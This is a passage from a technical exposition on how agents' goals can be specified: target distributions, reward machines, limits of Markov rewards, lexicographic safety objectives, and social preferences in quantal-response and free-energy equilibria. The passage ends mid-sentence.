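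This result shows that standard inference methods can do the planning. It does not fully answer the objection that curiosity is built into the formula, because Nuijten and his colleagues choose the extra factors to produce the terms they want. The factors are also unusual priors, since they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out.

Nuijten and colleagues tested the method in a T-maze, a maze where moves have random results, and a partially observable grid world called DoorKey. They report that the extra factors were enough to make agents seek information. In the maze with random results, choosing each action based on the current state worked better than following a fixed sequence. They also report that splitting the calculation by time step let the method handle the grid world, which was too large for existing active inference programs that store their models as tables.

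### Preferences that no state can satisfy

Preferences over states and preferences over observations can lead to different choices. Suppose the player knows which arm holds the reward and can send a friend into either one, but will never hear what happened to him. If her preferences are over states, she sends him to the arm with the reward. If they are only over her own observations, she is indifferent, because she will see the same thing either way.

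A designer might want a single target to express both kinds of preference. Champion and colleagues show that this isn't always possible. They consider two hidden states and two observations. In terms of a lamp, it shines blue 60 per cent of the time in the first state and 40 per cent of the time in the second. Suppose the agent's target has blue 80 per cent of the time. If $w$ is the preferred probability of the first state, then

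$$0.6\,w + 0.4\,(1 - w) = 0.8$$

which gives $w = 2$. The second state would need a probability of −1, so no distribution over states matches this preference. Any valid preference over states implies a preference for blue somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, and rescaling the impossible answer doesn't help, because the equation has only one solution.

The restriction comes from requiring the target to contain the real relationship between states and observations. A designer can avoid it by combining $p^*(o)$ with the agent's beliefs $q(s \mid o, \pi)$, as in the second split of $G$. The target then depends on the plan, so it no longer expresses one fixed preference over states.

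Champion and colleagues wanted a single definition from which all four formulas in the literature would follow. Two of these are the splits that compare observations, and the other two are based on states. If the definition is risk over observations plus ambiguity, the information-gain formula equals it and the two state-based formulas are upper bounds, provided the preferences are valid. But no one has derived this definition from more basic principles. Risk over states plus ambiguity has a published derivation, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. But if that is the definition, the two observation-based formulas are only lower bounds, and a plan that minimises a lower bound need not minimise the quantity it bounds.

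### How precisely to state a goal

The designer also has to decide how sharply the target should single out a goal, and whether it should cover the steps on the way. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (December 2025) tests four combinations of these choices in a three-by-three grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right one. It could see which square it was on, so its position was never ambiguous, but it had to learn what its moves did. Its expected free energy therefore included a reward for *novelty*, which is how much it expected to learn about the effects of its moves.

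A *hard* goal puts nearly all of the target's probability on one square. A *soft* goal spreads the probability over the grid according to how many steps each square is from the goal. *Goal shaping* gives the agent a separate target for each time step, and together these targets describe a route. Without it, the target is the same at every time step. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes of five time steps. Of the 256 four-move sequences an agent could choose from, six lead to the goal.

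| Goal | With shaping | Without shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth on | At the goal 14.2% of the time |
| Soft | Success fell below 100% in several episodes, even after the main learning phase | At the goal 15% of the time |

The percentages in the last column are probably shares of time steps, which would make 20 per cent the highest possible score, because even the shortest route reaches the goal only at the last of the five steps. Without shaping, both kinds of agent improved at first, did much worse around episode 50 and then recovered. After that, at least 60 per cent of them succeeded in most episodes. The gap between soft and hard goals is too small to mean much with ten agents of each kind.

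Only the agents with hard, shaped goals clearly rated a successful sequence above the unsuccessful ones. The others still reached the goal most of the time because of how they chose each move. For every possible next move, they added up the probabilities of all the sequences that took it, then made the move with the highest total rather than following the most probable sequence. In the maze with four doors, the same rule led a walker away from the best route. It helped here because all six successful sequences consist only of moves down and to the right, so their probabilities added to the totals for those moves even when no single sequence stood out.

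The agents with hard, shaped goals succeeded but learned less about the grid. They settled on one route, while the agents without shaping eventually found all six. The researchers suggest that knowing more routes could make an agent more robust if something blocked its usual path, but the experiment had no obstacles to test this. They also note that in more complex environments a designer may be unable to specify the whole route in advance, so the agent has to explore to find one.

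## Errands in a fixed order: preferences that depend on history

Some of the agents in the grid had a separate target for each time step, but separate targets can't express every preference about a sequence. Suppose a man has lunch at café A or café B on two successive days and wants to go to a different café on the second day. His target gives the sequences AB and BA a probability of 0.45 each, and AA and BB 0.05 each. Each café then has a probability of 0.5 on each day, so two separate daily targets would express no preference.

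Separate rewards for each day don't work either. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, the target makes AB and BA better than AA and BB by $\ln 9$, or 2.20 units of utility. If the utility were the sum of a reward $r_1$ for the first lunch and a reward $r_2$ for the second, then

$$U(AB) + U(BA) = r_1(A) + r_2(B) + r_1(B) + r_2(A) = U(AA) + U(BB)$$

But the left-hand side has to be larger by 4.39, and changing $\beta$ only rescales the gap. A designer could build the dependence on history into the reference distribution, but then the reference would express the preference and the rewards would add nothing. A *non-Markovian utility*, like this one, depends on the history and cannot be written as a sum of rewards for single states and actions.

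The man can match his target exactly if he remembers one bit, where he ate on the first day. He picks the first café at random and switches with probability 0.9, so AB and BA each have probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Without that memory, the best he can do is choose A with probability 0.75 on the first day and B with probability 0.75 on the second, or the reverse. He then eats at different cafés only 62.5 per cent of the time, and his divergence from the target is 0.498. Tossing a fair coin each day gives a slightly larger divergence of 0.511.

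### Keeping track of progress

A woman has to collect a parcel from a depot and then post it. She makes three visits, each to the depot or the post office, and by default she picks between them at random. Going to the post office helps only if she already has the parcel, so no fixed reward for each visit can describe the errand. Suppose a completed errand has utility $\ln 9$, an uncompleted one has utility 0, and $\beta = 1$. She visits the depot and later the post office in four of the eight possible sequences. The target makes each of these four nine times as probable as each of the others, so she completes the errand 90 per cent of the time under the target, compared with 50 per cent by default.

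To choose well, she needs to know how far she has got with her errands, but not everywhere she has been. A *reward machine* is an automaton that records this progress. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for moving between machine states as events occur, and a rule that assigns rewards to each move. The woman's machine has three states: no parcel, parcel in hand and parcel posted. A visit to the depot moves it from the first to the second. A visit to the post office then moves it to the third and gives a reward of $\ln 9$. All other visits leave its state unchanged and give no reward.

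The enlarged state $(s, u)$ combines the world's state $s$ with the machine's state $u$. When the world moves to $s'$, the machine moves to $u'$ according to its rule. The reward now depends only on the current step, so we can compute backward messages as we did for the maze, with $(s, u)$ in place of $s$. The table gives the messages for the errand, with a dash for each combination that cannot occur.

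| Progress | 3 visits left | 2 visits left | 1 visit left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel in hand | – | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Parcel posted | – | – | 1 | 1 |

When she has the parcel and one visit left, for example, the message is 5, the average of 9 for the post office and 1 for the depot, and she posts the parcel 90 per cent of the time. The message is lower once the parcel is posted, because messages include only rewards still to come. At the start, the message is 7 after a visit to the depot and 3 after a visit to the post office, so she goes to the depot first 70 per cent of the time. Her policy gives each successful sequence a probability of 0.225 and each unsuccessful one 0.025, exactly as in the target.

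Adding memory multiplies the size of the calculation. On the earlier grid of 121 street corners, this errand needs 3 × 121 = 363 joint states, and therefore three times as many messages at each step. Ten tasks in a fixed order need 11 levels of progress, or 1,331 joint states. If the woman can do the ten tasks in any order, she has to remember which ones she has finished, which takes $2^{10}$ = 1,024 machine states and 123,904 joint states. Remembering her whole history would take even more states, since 20 choices between two places produce more than a million histories.

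A machine with a fixed number of states also cannot count without limit, so it cannot always check whether she has posted as many parcels as she collected if runs can be arbitrarily long. If there are finitely many trajectories of a fixed length, a large enough machine always exists, because it can have one state for every possible history.

### Goals that no reward function captures

Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a reward. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is to follow a particular deterministic policy, a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it always works.

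Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider goals with more structure: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that for each kind, some goals in some environments have no suitable Markov reward. In one example, an agent moves between two places with the same two actions and should choose a different action in each, so two policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes both optimal makes either action optimal in either place, so the two policies that repeat an action are also optimal. This is the same problem as the two cafés. In another example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, but its state contains only its position.

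Abel and his colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real goals are not random sets of policies, so these shares don't measure how often a designer will run into the problem. The researchers also prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both.

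Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms from the paraglider's case and a fifth, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any event $e$ and any two possible futures $L$ and $M$,

$$u(e \cdot L) - u(e \cdot M) = \gamma(e)\,\big[u(L) - u(M)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(e) \le 1$$

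where $e \cdot L$ means that $e$ happens first and $L$ follows. An event may shrink the difference between two futures but may not reverse it. The man's lunches violate this condition, because a first lunch at A makes B the better choice for the second day, and a first lunch at B makes A better. If all five axioms hold, then a Markov reward exists, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that may vary from step to step.

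If only the first four axioms hold, there is still a utility over histories. Bowling and colleagues show that one can then define the reward for each step as the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the right total, but an agent generally needs a complete memory of the past to compute them. A reward machine works when a summary of the past is enough. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the five axioms settle the hypothesis on its own terms, and uses them to argue that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour.

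Adding memory to the state solves the problems of the two places and the constant direction, so the negative results hold only for a given description of the state. A designer who can choose the description can avoid them, but this requires the extra computation described above.

#### Several objectives and risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that engineers often have. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best one. They prove that when an agent has several objectives, a single Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of the objectives. Such a reward therefore cannot express giving one objective absolute priority, maximizing the lowest of several scores, or meeting as many thresholds as possible.

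A utility over trajectories can express some of these goals, depending on where the averaging happens. Suppose an agent has time for only one of two jobs and tosses a coin to choose. Each job has an expected score of 0.5, so the lower of the two expected scores is 0.5. But whichever job the agent skips scores 0, so the expected value of the lower score is 0. A utility over trajectories can represent the second quantity but not the first, which depends on the whole distribution.

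For risk, Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can turn an agent's total return into a curved function of that return, such as its square root or logarithm. This is why the gambler with a square-root utility had to remember how much she had already earned. The proof covers every possible trajectory, but in a tree-shaped environment that gives reward only at the end, any transformation is possible because each final state has only one history.

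Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. If it scores each plan by the mean of its total minus more than twice the variance, its best plan is to choose whichever number it did not get, much as the man alternates between cafés. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and note that adding to the state overcomes it. But a variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, the agent would prefer a sure 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, although it prefers 1 to 0. No utility over trajectories can reproduce both preferences, however much the agent remembers.

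### Where trajectory targets fit

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider only policies that depend on the current state, which leaves out agents with memory unless the memory is part of the state.

None of the practical methods can express every preference. *Linear temporal logic* describes goals with statements about time, such as "she eventually posts the parcel". If she posts it with a probability of 0.001 each day, she is certain to post it eventually, but if the daily probability is zero, she never will. Reward machines with discounting cannot reproduce this jump from never to certain, because their scores change gradually with the policy. But a logical statement is only true or false of a trajectory, so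 it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, as rewards can.

Functions that assign any real number to each trajectory can express preferences that Markov rewards cannot. If the set of trajectories is finite and the reference distribution gives each one a positive probability, a target distribution contains the same information as such a function.

As the paraglider's lotteries showed, the divergence objective depends on the whole distribution, not only on expected utility. It therefore belongs to the class that Subramani and colleagues call functions from trajectory lotteries, but such objectives make up only part of that class. Like expected utility, the divergence objective cannot express a preference for a trajectory to happen at least half the time, with complete indifference above that level. Subramani and colleagues show that a function applied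 to the expected return can express this preference, but they suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general.

### What could have happened

Skalse and Abate also consider *modal* goals, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. In their example, the agent must always be able to return to the starting point, but it doesn't have to go back.

Suppose a courier is told to make sure she can always return to the depot. She drives down a one-way ramp and spends the rest of the day at the bottom. In one town, another road leads back up to the depot, and in a second town there is none. Her day is the same in both towns, but she has broken the instruction only in the second. A single utility function over trajectories has to give both days the same value. Putting each town's dynamics into the reference distribution doesn't help, because that changes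 the day's probability but not its utility.

A designer who knows the town can still give a low utility to every trajectory that leads into a trap. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as a modal goal does. No single reward does so in all environments, unless the goal's dependence on the dynamics makes no real difference. They object that to find the right reward, the designer must know the environment in enough detail to list every state from which the agent cannot return. Another option is to include "a way back exists" in the description of the state, which makes the possibility part of the trajectory but requires something to keep that entry accurate.

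They suggest that modal goals could be useful for a robot that trains in a simulator. If the simulator underestimates some dangers, a robot that avoids states from which it could quickly get into danger may be safer than one that avoids only the dangerous states.

A target also cannot depend on what an agent would do in situations that never arise. If nobody ever offers the courier a bribe, her trajectories are the same whether or not she would have accepted one. Abel and colleagues give an example in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not count such preferences as goals, because both policies produce the same histories. An employer may still care about the difference, perhaps because somebody might offer a bribe one day. If an offer has positive probability, a target can distinguish an honest courier from a dishonest one, but the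 difference in divergence shrinks as the offer becomes less likely.

### Options that someone cannot compare

A woman cannot decide whether to take a job abroad or stay near her parents, even after her employer slightly raises the salary for the job abroad. If she had been indifferent, the extra money would have decided it, so her preferences violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that writing a goal as a reward function rules out such incomparable options. A target distribution has the same limitation. It can express indifference by giving two trajectories equal probability, but any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie.

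A set of targets can represent her preferences better. With a uniform reference, suppose she has these two:

| Option | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Abroad, higher salary | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Stay | 0.25 | 0.45 |

If we say she prefers one option to another only when both targets agree, she prefers the higher salary to the lower one but cannot compare either offer with staying. Bowling and colleagues note that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. But an agent sometimes has to choose between options it cannot compare, so it needs a further rule for doing so.

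### Forbidden trajectories

A designer can prohibit a trajectory by giving it a probability of zero under the target, which amounts to a utility of minus infinity. This works if the agent can avoid the trajectory with certainty. Suppose the courier must cross a river by one of two bridges, and she loses the parcel in the river on 10 per cent of crossings by the old bridge and 0.1 per cent by the new one. If the target gives losing the parcel a probability of zero, every policy has an infinite divergence from the target, so she has no reason to prefer the new bridge.

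Conditioning on success leads to a different problem. If couriers choose bridges at random and we copy those who still have their parcels, we take the old bridge 47 per cent of the time. The method is supposed to treat the loss as infinitely bad, but it deducts only $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105, for a 10 per cent chance of it. With $\beta = 1$, a time saving worth 0.11 units of utility would therefore be enough to make the old bridge the more popular choice.

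Replacing the zero with a small positive number, as in the hard goals of *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, makes the divergence finite. Another fix is to keep the zero but put the target first in the divergence. The table shows the divergence for each bridge, based only on whether the parcel survives.

| Target probability of a loss | Old bridge | New bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | infinite | infinite |
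| One in a million | 1.056 | 0.006 |
| One in a million million | 2.438 | 0.020 |
| Zero, with the target first | 0.105 | 0.001 |

All the finite rows rank the bridges correctly. But giving a loss a small positive probability under the target replaces the prohibition with a finite penalty, which grows slowly as that probability shrinks. Making a loss a million times less probable little more than doubles the divergence for the old bridge. Putting the target first makes the divergence infinite whenever the agent never does something the target allows. This order can also favour a bad option that lies between good ones, as in Levine's example of a policy with one peak.

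A designer can instead prohibit actions, such as crossing the old bridge, by giving them a default probability of zero. The courier can comply fully because she decides which bridge to take, just as Todorov's agents never walk through walls. But the designer has to know in advance which actions are too dangerous, and banning every action with some risk would leave the courier unable to cross at all.

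#### Safety first, then utility

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, replace the single number with two. They assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than none. Suppose the courier prefers a fast delivery to a slow one when both are safe. If we add any chance of the disaster to the fast delivery, she prefers the slow, safe one. No probability of disaster makes her indifferent between the two, which violates continuity.

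They prove that if the other axioms still hold, and continuity holds among the safe outcomes, the agent first compares its chances of avoiding the disaster. It compares expected utility only if those chances are equal. Such a ranking is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. The courier therefore takes the new bridge even if the detour lasts all day.

For sequences, they add an assumption that past events do not change the ranking of possible futures, except for events that end the sequence. Let $u_1$ be the probability of safety minus one, and let $u_2$ be the number that breaks ties. If an event $e$ with reward $r(e)$ does not end the sequence, and $\tau$ follows, then

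$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \Big(u_1(\tau),\;\; \big(1 + u_1(\tau)\big)\, r(e) + \gamma(e)\, u_2(\tau)\Big)$$

The factor $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe, so a reward counts for less when a disaster is more likely to follow it.

No finite penalty enforces the priority at every level of risk. If the penalty for losing the parcel is 1,000 and the reward for a faster route is 1, the courier will take the faster route whenever it adds less than one in a thousand to the risk of loss. In a known environment with only a few routes, a large enough penalty may still lead to the right choice, and Shakerinava and colleagues accept that an ordinary reward can be enough in that case. Skalse and Abate prove that priorities do not reduce to a single reward when that reward must rank all policies, including random mixtures of routes whose risks differ by arbitrarily small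 amounts.

Engineers often use a constraint instead, such as a limit of 5 per cent on the chance of losing the parcel. If the old bridge is faster, the courier should take it 49.5 per cent of the time, which brings her risk exactly to the limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can violate independence as well as continuity. Lexicographic preferences satisfy independence, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, for them, some deterministic policy is always optimal with suitable discounting. Under a constraint, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

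The weakness of a strict priority is that the second comparison matters only when the risks are exactly equal. If one bridge is safer by one crossing in a billion, the courier must take it, however slow or expensive it is. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend lexicographic objectives only where no trade-off is acceptable, and admit that such cases may be less common in practice.

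## Two players: preferences about what happens to others

The courier's target covered only her own deliveries. When two people act in the same world, a trajectory also records what the other person does and receives. A target over these joint trajectories can therefore express altruism, spite or a dislike of inequality in the same notation as a preference for the river path.

Two players, Ana and Ben, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, Ana gets more by defecting whatever Ben does, but both players get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. We can make Ana care about what Ben gets by setting her utility to her own payoff plus $\lambda$ times his. She is altruistic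 if $\lambda$ is positive, spiteful if it is negative, and selfish if it is zero.

### Disliking inequality

Some people care less about how much others get than about the gap. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, describe such a person, in a group of $n$ people with payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, by the utility

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{a_i}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \frac{b_i}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

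The number $a_i$ ($\alpha_i$ in Fehr and Schmidt) measures how much person $i$ minds having less than others, and $b_i$ ($\beta_i$) measures how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $a_i \ge b_i \ge 0$, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that $b_i < 1$, so nobody would throw away money just to reduce their advantage.

The table gives Ana's target over the four joint outcomes, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference. In the last column, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$.

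| Ana, Ben | Payoffs | Spiteful, λ = −0.5 | Selfish, λ = 0 | Altruistic, λ = 0.8 | Averse to inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.9% | 11.7% | 51.4% | 66.5% |
| Only Ana cooperates | 0, 5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| Only Ben cooperates | 5, 0 | 96.0% | 86.2% | 34.5% | 24.5% |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 9.0% |

If Ben is selfish too, his target puts 86 per cent on the outcome in which only Ana cooperates, while hers puts 86 per cent on the outcome in which only he does, so they cannot both achieve their targets. Ana also cannot take her policy directly from her target, because it assumes that Ben cooperates 98 per cent of the time. She cannot control his choice and has to predict it, as she does with the coin in the gamble.

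### How often two players cooperate

Let $p$ be the probability that Ben cooperates. Ana's expected utilities are

$$u(C) = p\,(3 + 3\lambda) + (1-p)\,5\lambda, \qquad u(D) = 5p + (1-p)(1 + \lambda)$$

and the difference between them is $4\lambda - 1 - (1+\lambda)\,p$. With a default policy that treats both actions alike, she follows the exponential rule, which economists call *logit choice*. If Ben has the same $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and they choose alike, her probability of cooperating must also be $p$, so

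$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[4\lambda - 1 - (1+\lambda)\,p]}}$$

Since $p$ is on both sides, we look for a fixed point, a value of $p$ at which the right-hand side equals $p$. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, starting from $p = 0.5$ gives 0.18. Putting 0.18 back in gives 0.23, and repeating this settles at 0.227. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the values are 0.79, 0.69, 0.72, 0.71, settling at 0.714. For every $\lambda$ in the next table, the right-hand side falls as $p$ rises, so there is only one fixed point.

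| λ | β = 1 | β = 5 | β very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5% | nearly 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 23% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 21% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 61% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 99% | 100% |

If we read noisy choice as limited deliberation, selfish players who cooperate 23 per cent of the time do so by mistake rather than out of kindness. These mistakes nearly disappear with $\beta = 5$, as do the altruists' defections, which make up 29 per cent of their choices at $\lambda = 0.8$.

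McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced this kind of solution in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player chooses better actions more often, but not always, and expects the same of everyone else. A slightly worse action is less likely but still possible, whereas in a *Nash equilibrium* each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a quantal response equilibrium always exists. With logit choice, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish, and in almost all games this selects one Nash equilibrium from several. They also fitted the model to data from various experiments. *Mean field games* describe very large populations and usually assume perfectly rational players. *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* extends quantal response to these games and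 also limits how far ahead the players plan.

For players who dislike inequality, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, the same calculation gives Ana an advantage of $6p - 5$ from cooperating, and at $\beta = 1$ the only solution is $p = 0.007$. These players cooperate far less than selfish players, even though their targets put more probability on mutual cooperation than the altruists' targets do. Being exploited has a utility of −4 for them, so a little doubt about whether the other player will cooperate is enough to make defecting the better choice.

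Ana also responds to her partner in opposite ways depending on whether she is altruistic or inequality-averse. At $\lambda = 0.8$, an altruistic Ana cooperates 90 per cent of the time with a partner who is certain to defect and only 60 per cent of the time with one who is certain to cooperate, because she gives up less by cooperating with the defector and helps him more. An inequality-averse Ana almost never cooperates with a partner who is certain to defect, but cooperates 73 per cent of the time with one who is certain to cooperate.

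#### Fair people in unfair markets

Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people seem fair in some experiments and selfish in others. People exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets, but not when two people bargain alone. Free riders undermine voluntary cooperation, but cooperation stays stable when players can punish them, even though punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Fehr and Schmidt argue that a population with some fair-minded people can produce all these results, because the rules of the situation determine whether the fair or the selfish members shape the outcome.

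For example, in a bargaining game, a proposer offers a responder 2 out of 10 units and proposes to keep 8. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. With $a = 0.8$, accepting has a utility of 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8 for the responder and refusing has a utility of 0, so with $\beta = 1$ the responder accepts only 6 per cent of the time. A selfish responder would accept 88 per cent of the time.

Suppose there is also a second responder, who is certain to accept, and the 2 units go at random to one of those who accept. The first responder can no longer prevent the inequality by refusing. Refusing leaves them with nothing, less than both of the others, for a utility of −4. Accepting gives an even chance of −4 or −1, which averages −2.5. With the same $a$ and $b$, the first responder now accepts 82 per cent of the time. An observer who saw only this version of the game might conclude that this person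 doesn't care about fairness.

### Reciprocity

Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) starts from the observation that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. No fixed $\lambda$ can describe this, because how much a person cares about someone else depends on what that other person has done. The utility must depend on history, as it did for the man who alternated between cafés.

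If Ana and Ben play twice, Ben's $\lambda$ in the second round could depend on what Ana did in the first, say 0.8 if she cooperated and −0.5 if she defected. Suppose he expects her to cooperate half of the time in the second round, whatever happened in the first. With $\beta = 1$, he then cooperates 79 per cent of the time if she cooperated in the first round and 4 per cent if she defected.

*Why social preferences matter* distinguishes reciprocity from cooperation that people keep up because they expect to gain from it later. Reciprocity means responding to a friendly or hostile act even when the responder can expect no material gain. The two are hard to tell apart in the middle of a long relationship, but in the last round only reciprocity gives a player a reason to return a favour.

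Intentions also matter in Rabin's formal theory. An offer of 2 out of 10 is mean if the proposer could have offered 5, and generous if the only alternative was to offer nothing, even though the payoffs and visible acts can be identical. A target over trajectories can distinguish the two offers only if the trajectory records which options the proposer had, just as the courier's instruction to keep a way back open required a record of which roads existed. The trajectory would also have to record what the proposer believed, because intentions depend on beliefs.

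### Free-Energy Equilibria

Quantal response equilibrium normally treats a game as a table of payoffs. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes an equilibrium for agents who see only part of the world and may be wrong about it. Each agent minimises the divergence between the future it predicts and the one it prefers. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) develops the theory in detail.

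Each agent $i$ has a *world model* $Q_i(h; \pi_i)$, which predicts how likely each joint trajectory $h$ is if the agent follows policy $\pi_i$. It contains the agent's beliefs about the environment, about what everyone will observe and about how the others will act. A separate *preference model* $\tilde p_i(h)$ is the target for the agent's utility $U_i$ and inverse temperature $\beta_i$, with a uniform reference. The agent minimises the *path divergence objective*, which Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues, in *Path Divergence Objective*, introduced for a single agent:

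$$G_i(\pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}\big(Q_i(h; \pi_i) \,\|\, \tilde p_i(h)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{Q_i(h; \pi_i)}\big[\log Q_i(h; \pi_i^0)\big]$$

Here $\pi_i^0$ is the agent's default policy, and smaller values of $G_i$ are better. Writing out the logarithms gives

$$G_i(\pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}\big(Q_i(h; \pi_i) \,\|\, Q_i(h; \pi_i^0)\big) - \beta_i\, \mathbb{E}[U_i] + \text{constant}$$

This is the identity from the beginning, with the agent's beliefs about the world and the other players included in the reference distribution. The agent is therefore penalized only for changing its own policy.

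A set of policies is an *independent free energy equilibrium* if no agent can lower its own $G_i$ by changing only its own policy. Hyland also defines a correlated version, in which an outside signal selects a joint plan and each agent must decide whether to follow the signal before hearing what it recommends. For a game in which everyone chooses once, he proves that the independent equilibria are exactly the solutions of

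$$\pi_i(a) \propto \pi_i^0(a)\, e^{\beta_i\, u_i(a)}$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given the other players' policies. This is the logit quantal response equilibrium with a default policy added. With a uniform default, Ana and Ben's 23 and 71 per cent are therefore free energy equilibria as well.

As every $\beta_i$ grows, independent equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and correlated equilibria approach *coarse correlated equilibria*, their counterpart for perfectly rational players. An equilibrium always exists in one-shot games, but Hyland leaves open whether one always exists when agents act repeatedly and see only part of the state.

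The results linking these equilibria to Nash and coarse correlated equilibria assume that everyone knows the game and the other players' policies. The framework can also describe agents who are wrong about them, and such errors can have large effects. If each inequality-averse player believes that the other cooperates 90 per cent of the time, each cooperates 60 per cent of the time instead of 0.7 per cent. Their excessive optimism brings them closer to what they both want. Hyland lists providing information as one way to influence agents, along with changing their preferences through rewards and changing their environment. For altruists with $\lambda = 0.8$, information that produced the same belief would lower the rate of cooperation from 71 to 64 per cent.

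#### A selfish social preference

Hyland splits the divergence from the preference model into several parts. One part, which he calls *social preferences*, measures the gap between the observations and actions an agent expects of others and those it would prefer. He gives empathy and inequity aversion as examples of what this part can express.

The social preferences term measures more than concern for others. A selfish Ana still wants Ben to cooperate, because when she defects she gets 5 if he cooperates and 1 if he doesn't. Her preference model therefore covers his actions, even though she doesn't care what he receives. At the selfish equilibrium with $\beta = 1$, her social preferences term is about 2.4, although $\lambda$ is zero. A large value can therefore mean either that she cares about Ben or that she would like to exploit him. To tell which, we need to know how her utility depends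 on his payoff.

### What could refute the theory

Economists disagree about whether quantal response equilibrium makes testable predictions. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that the theory can fit any distribution of behaviour in any one-shot game, even under strong restrictions on the unobserved errors, so a good fit is no evidence for it. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* argues that the theory restricts the data strongly, even if the exact form of the response is unspecified.

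The two claims rest on different assumptions about errors. Haile and colleagues let the distribution of errors differ between actions, so a large error on cooperation alone can make selfish players cooperate often. The opposing account imposes four axioms on how choices respond to utility, including that players choose better actions more often than worse ones. Selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma must then cooperate less than half the time, and an experiment could contradict this prediction. Haile and colleagues accept that additional assumptions make tests possible.

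That restriction disappears if the default policy can be chosen freely. Selfish players who cooperate by default 93 per cent of the time have an equilibrium cooperation rate of 71 per cent at $\beta = 1$, the same as altruists with a neutral default, so habit is as hard to separate from desire with two players as with one.

Changing the stakes can distinguish altruists from selfish players with a cooperative habit, provided that the default and $\beta$ stay the same. If all payoffs double, the altruists' cooperation rises to 81 per cent and the selfish players' falls to 44 per cent.

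### Separate aims and a joint aim

Hyland and colleagues suggest studying cooperation by contrasting free energy equilibria with *joint* free energy minimisation. They would do this by extending concepts from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to produce desirable outcomes. In a simple version of this contrast, based on the prisoner's dilemma, one planner chooses independent policies for two selfish players to minimise the sum of their free energies.

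Let each player's score be expected payoff minus the divergence from a coin toss, so that larger values are better, and keep $\beta = 1$. The planner's best rate of cooperation solves

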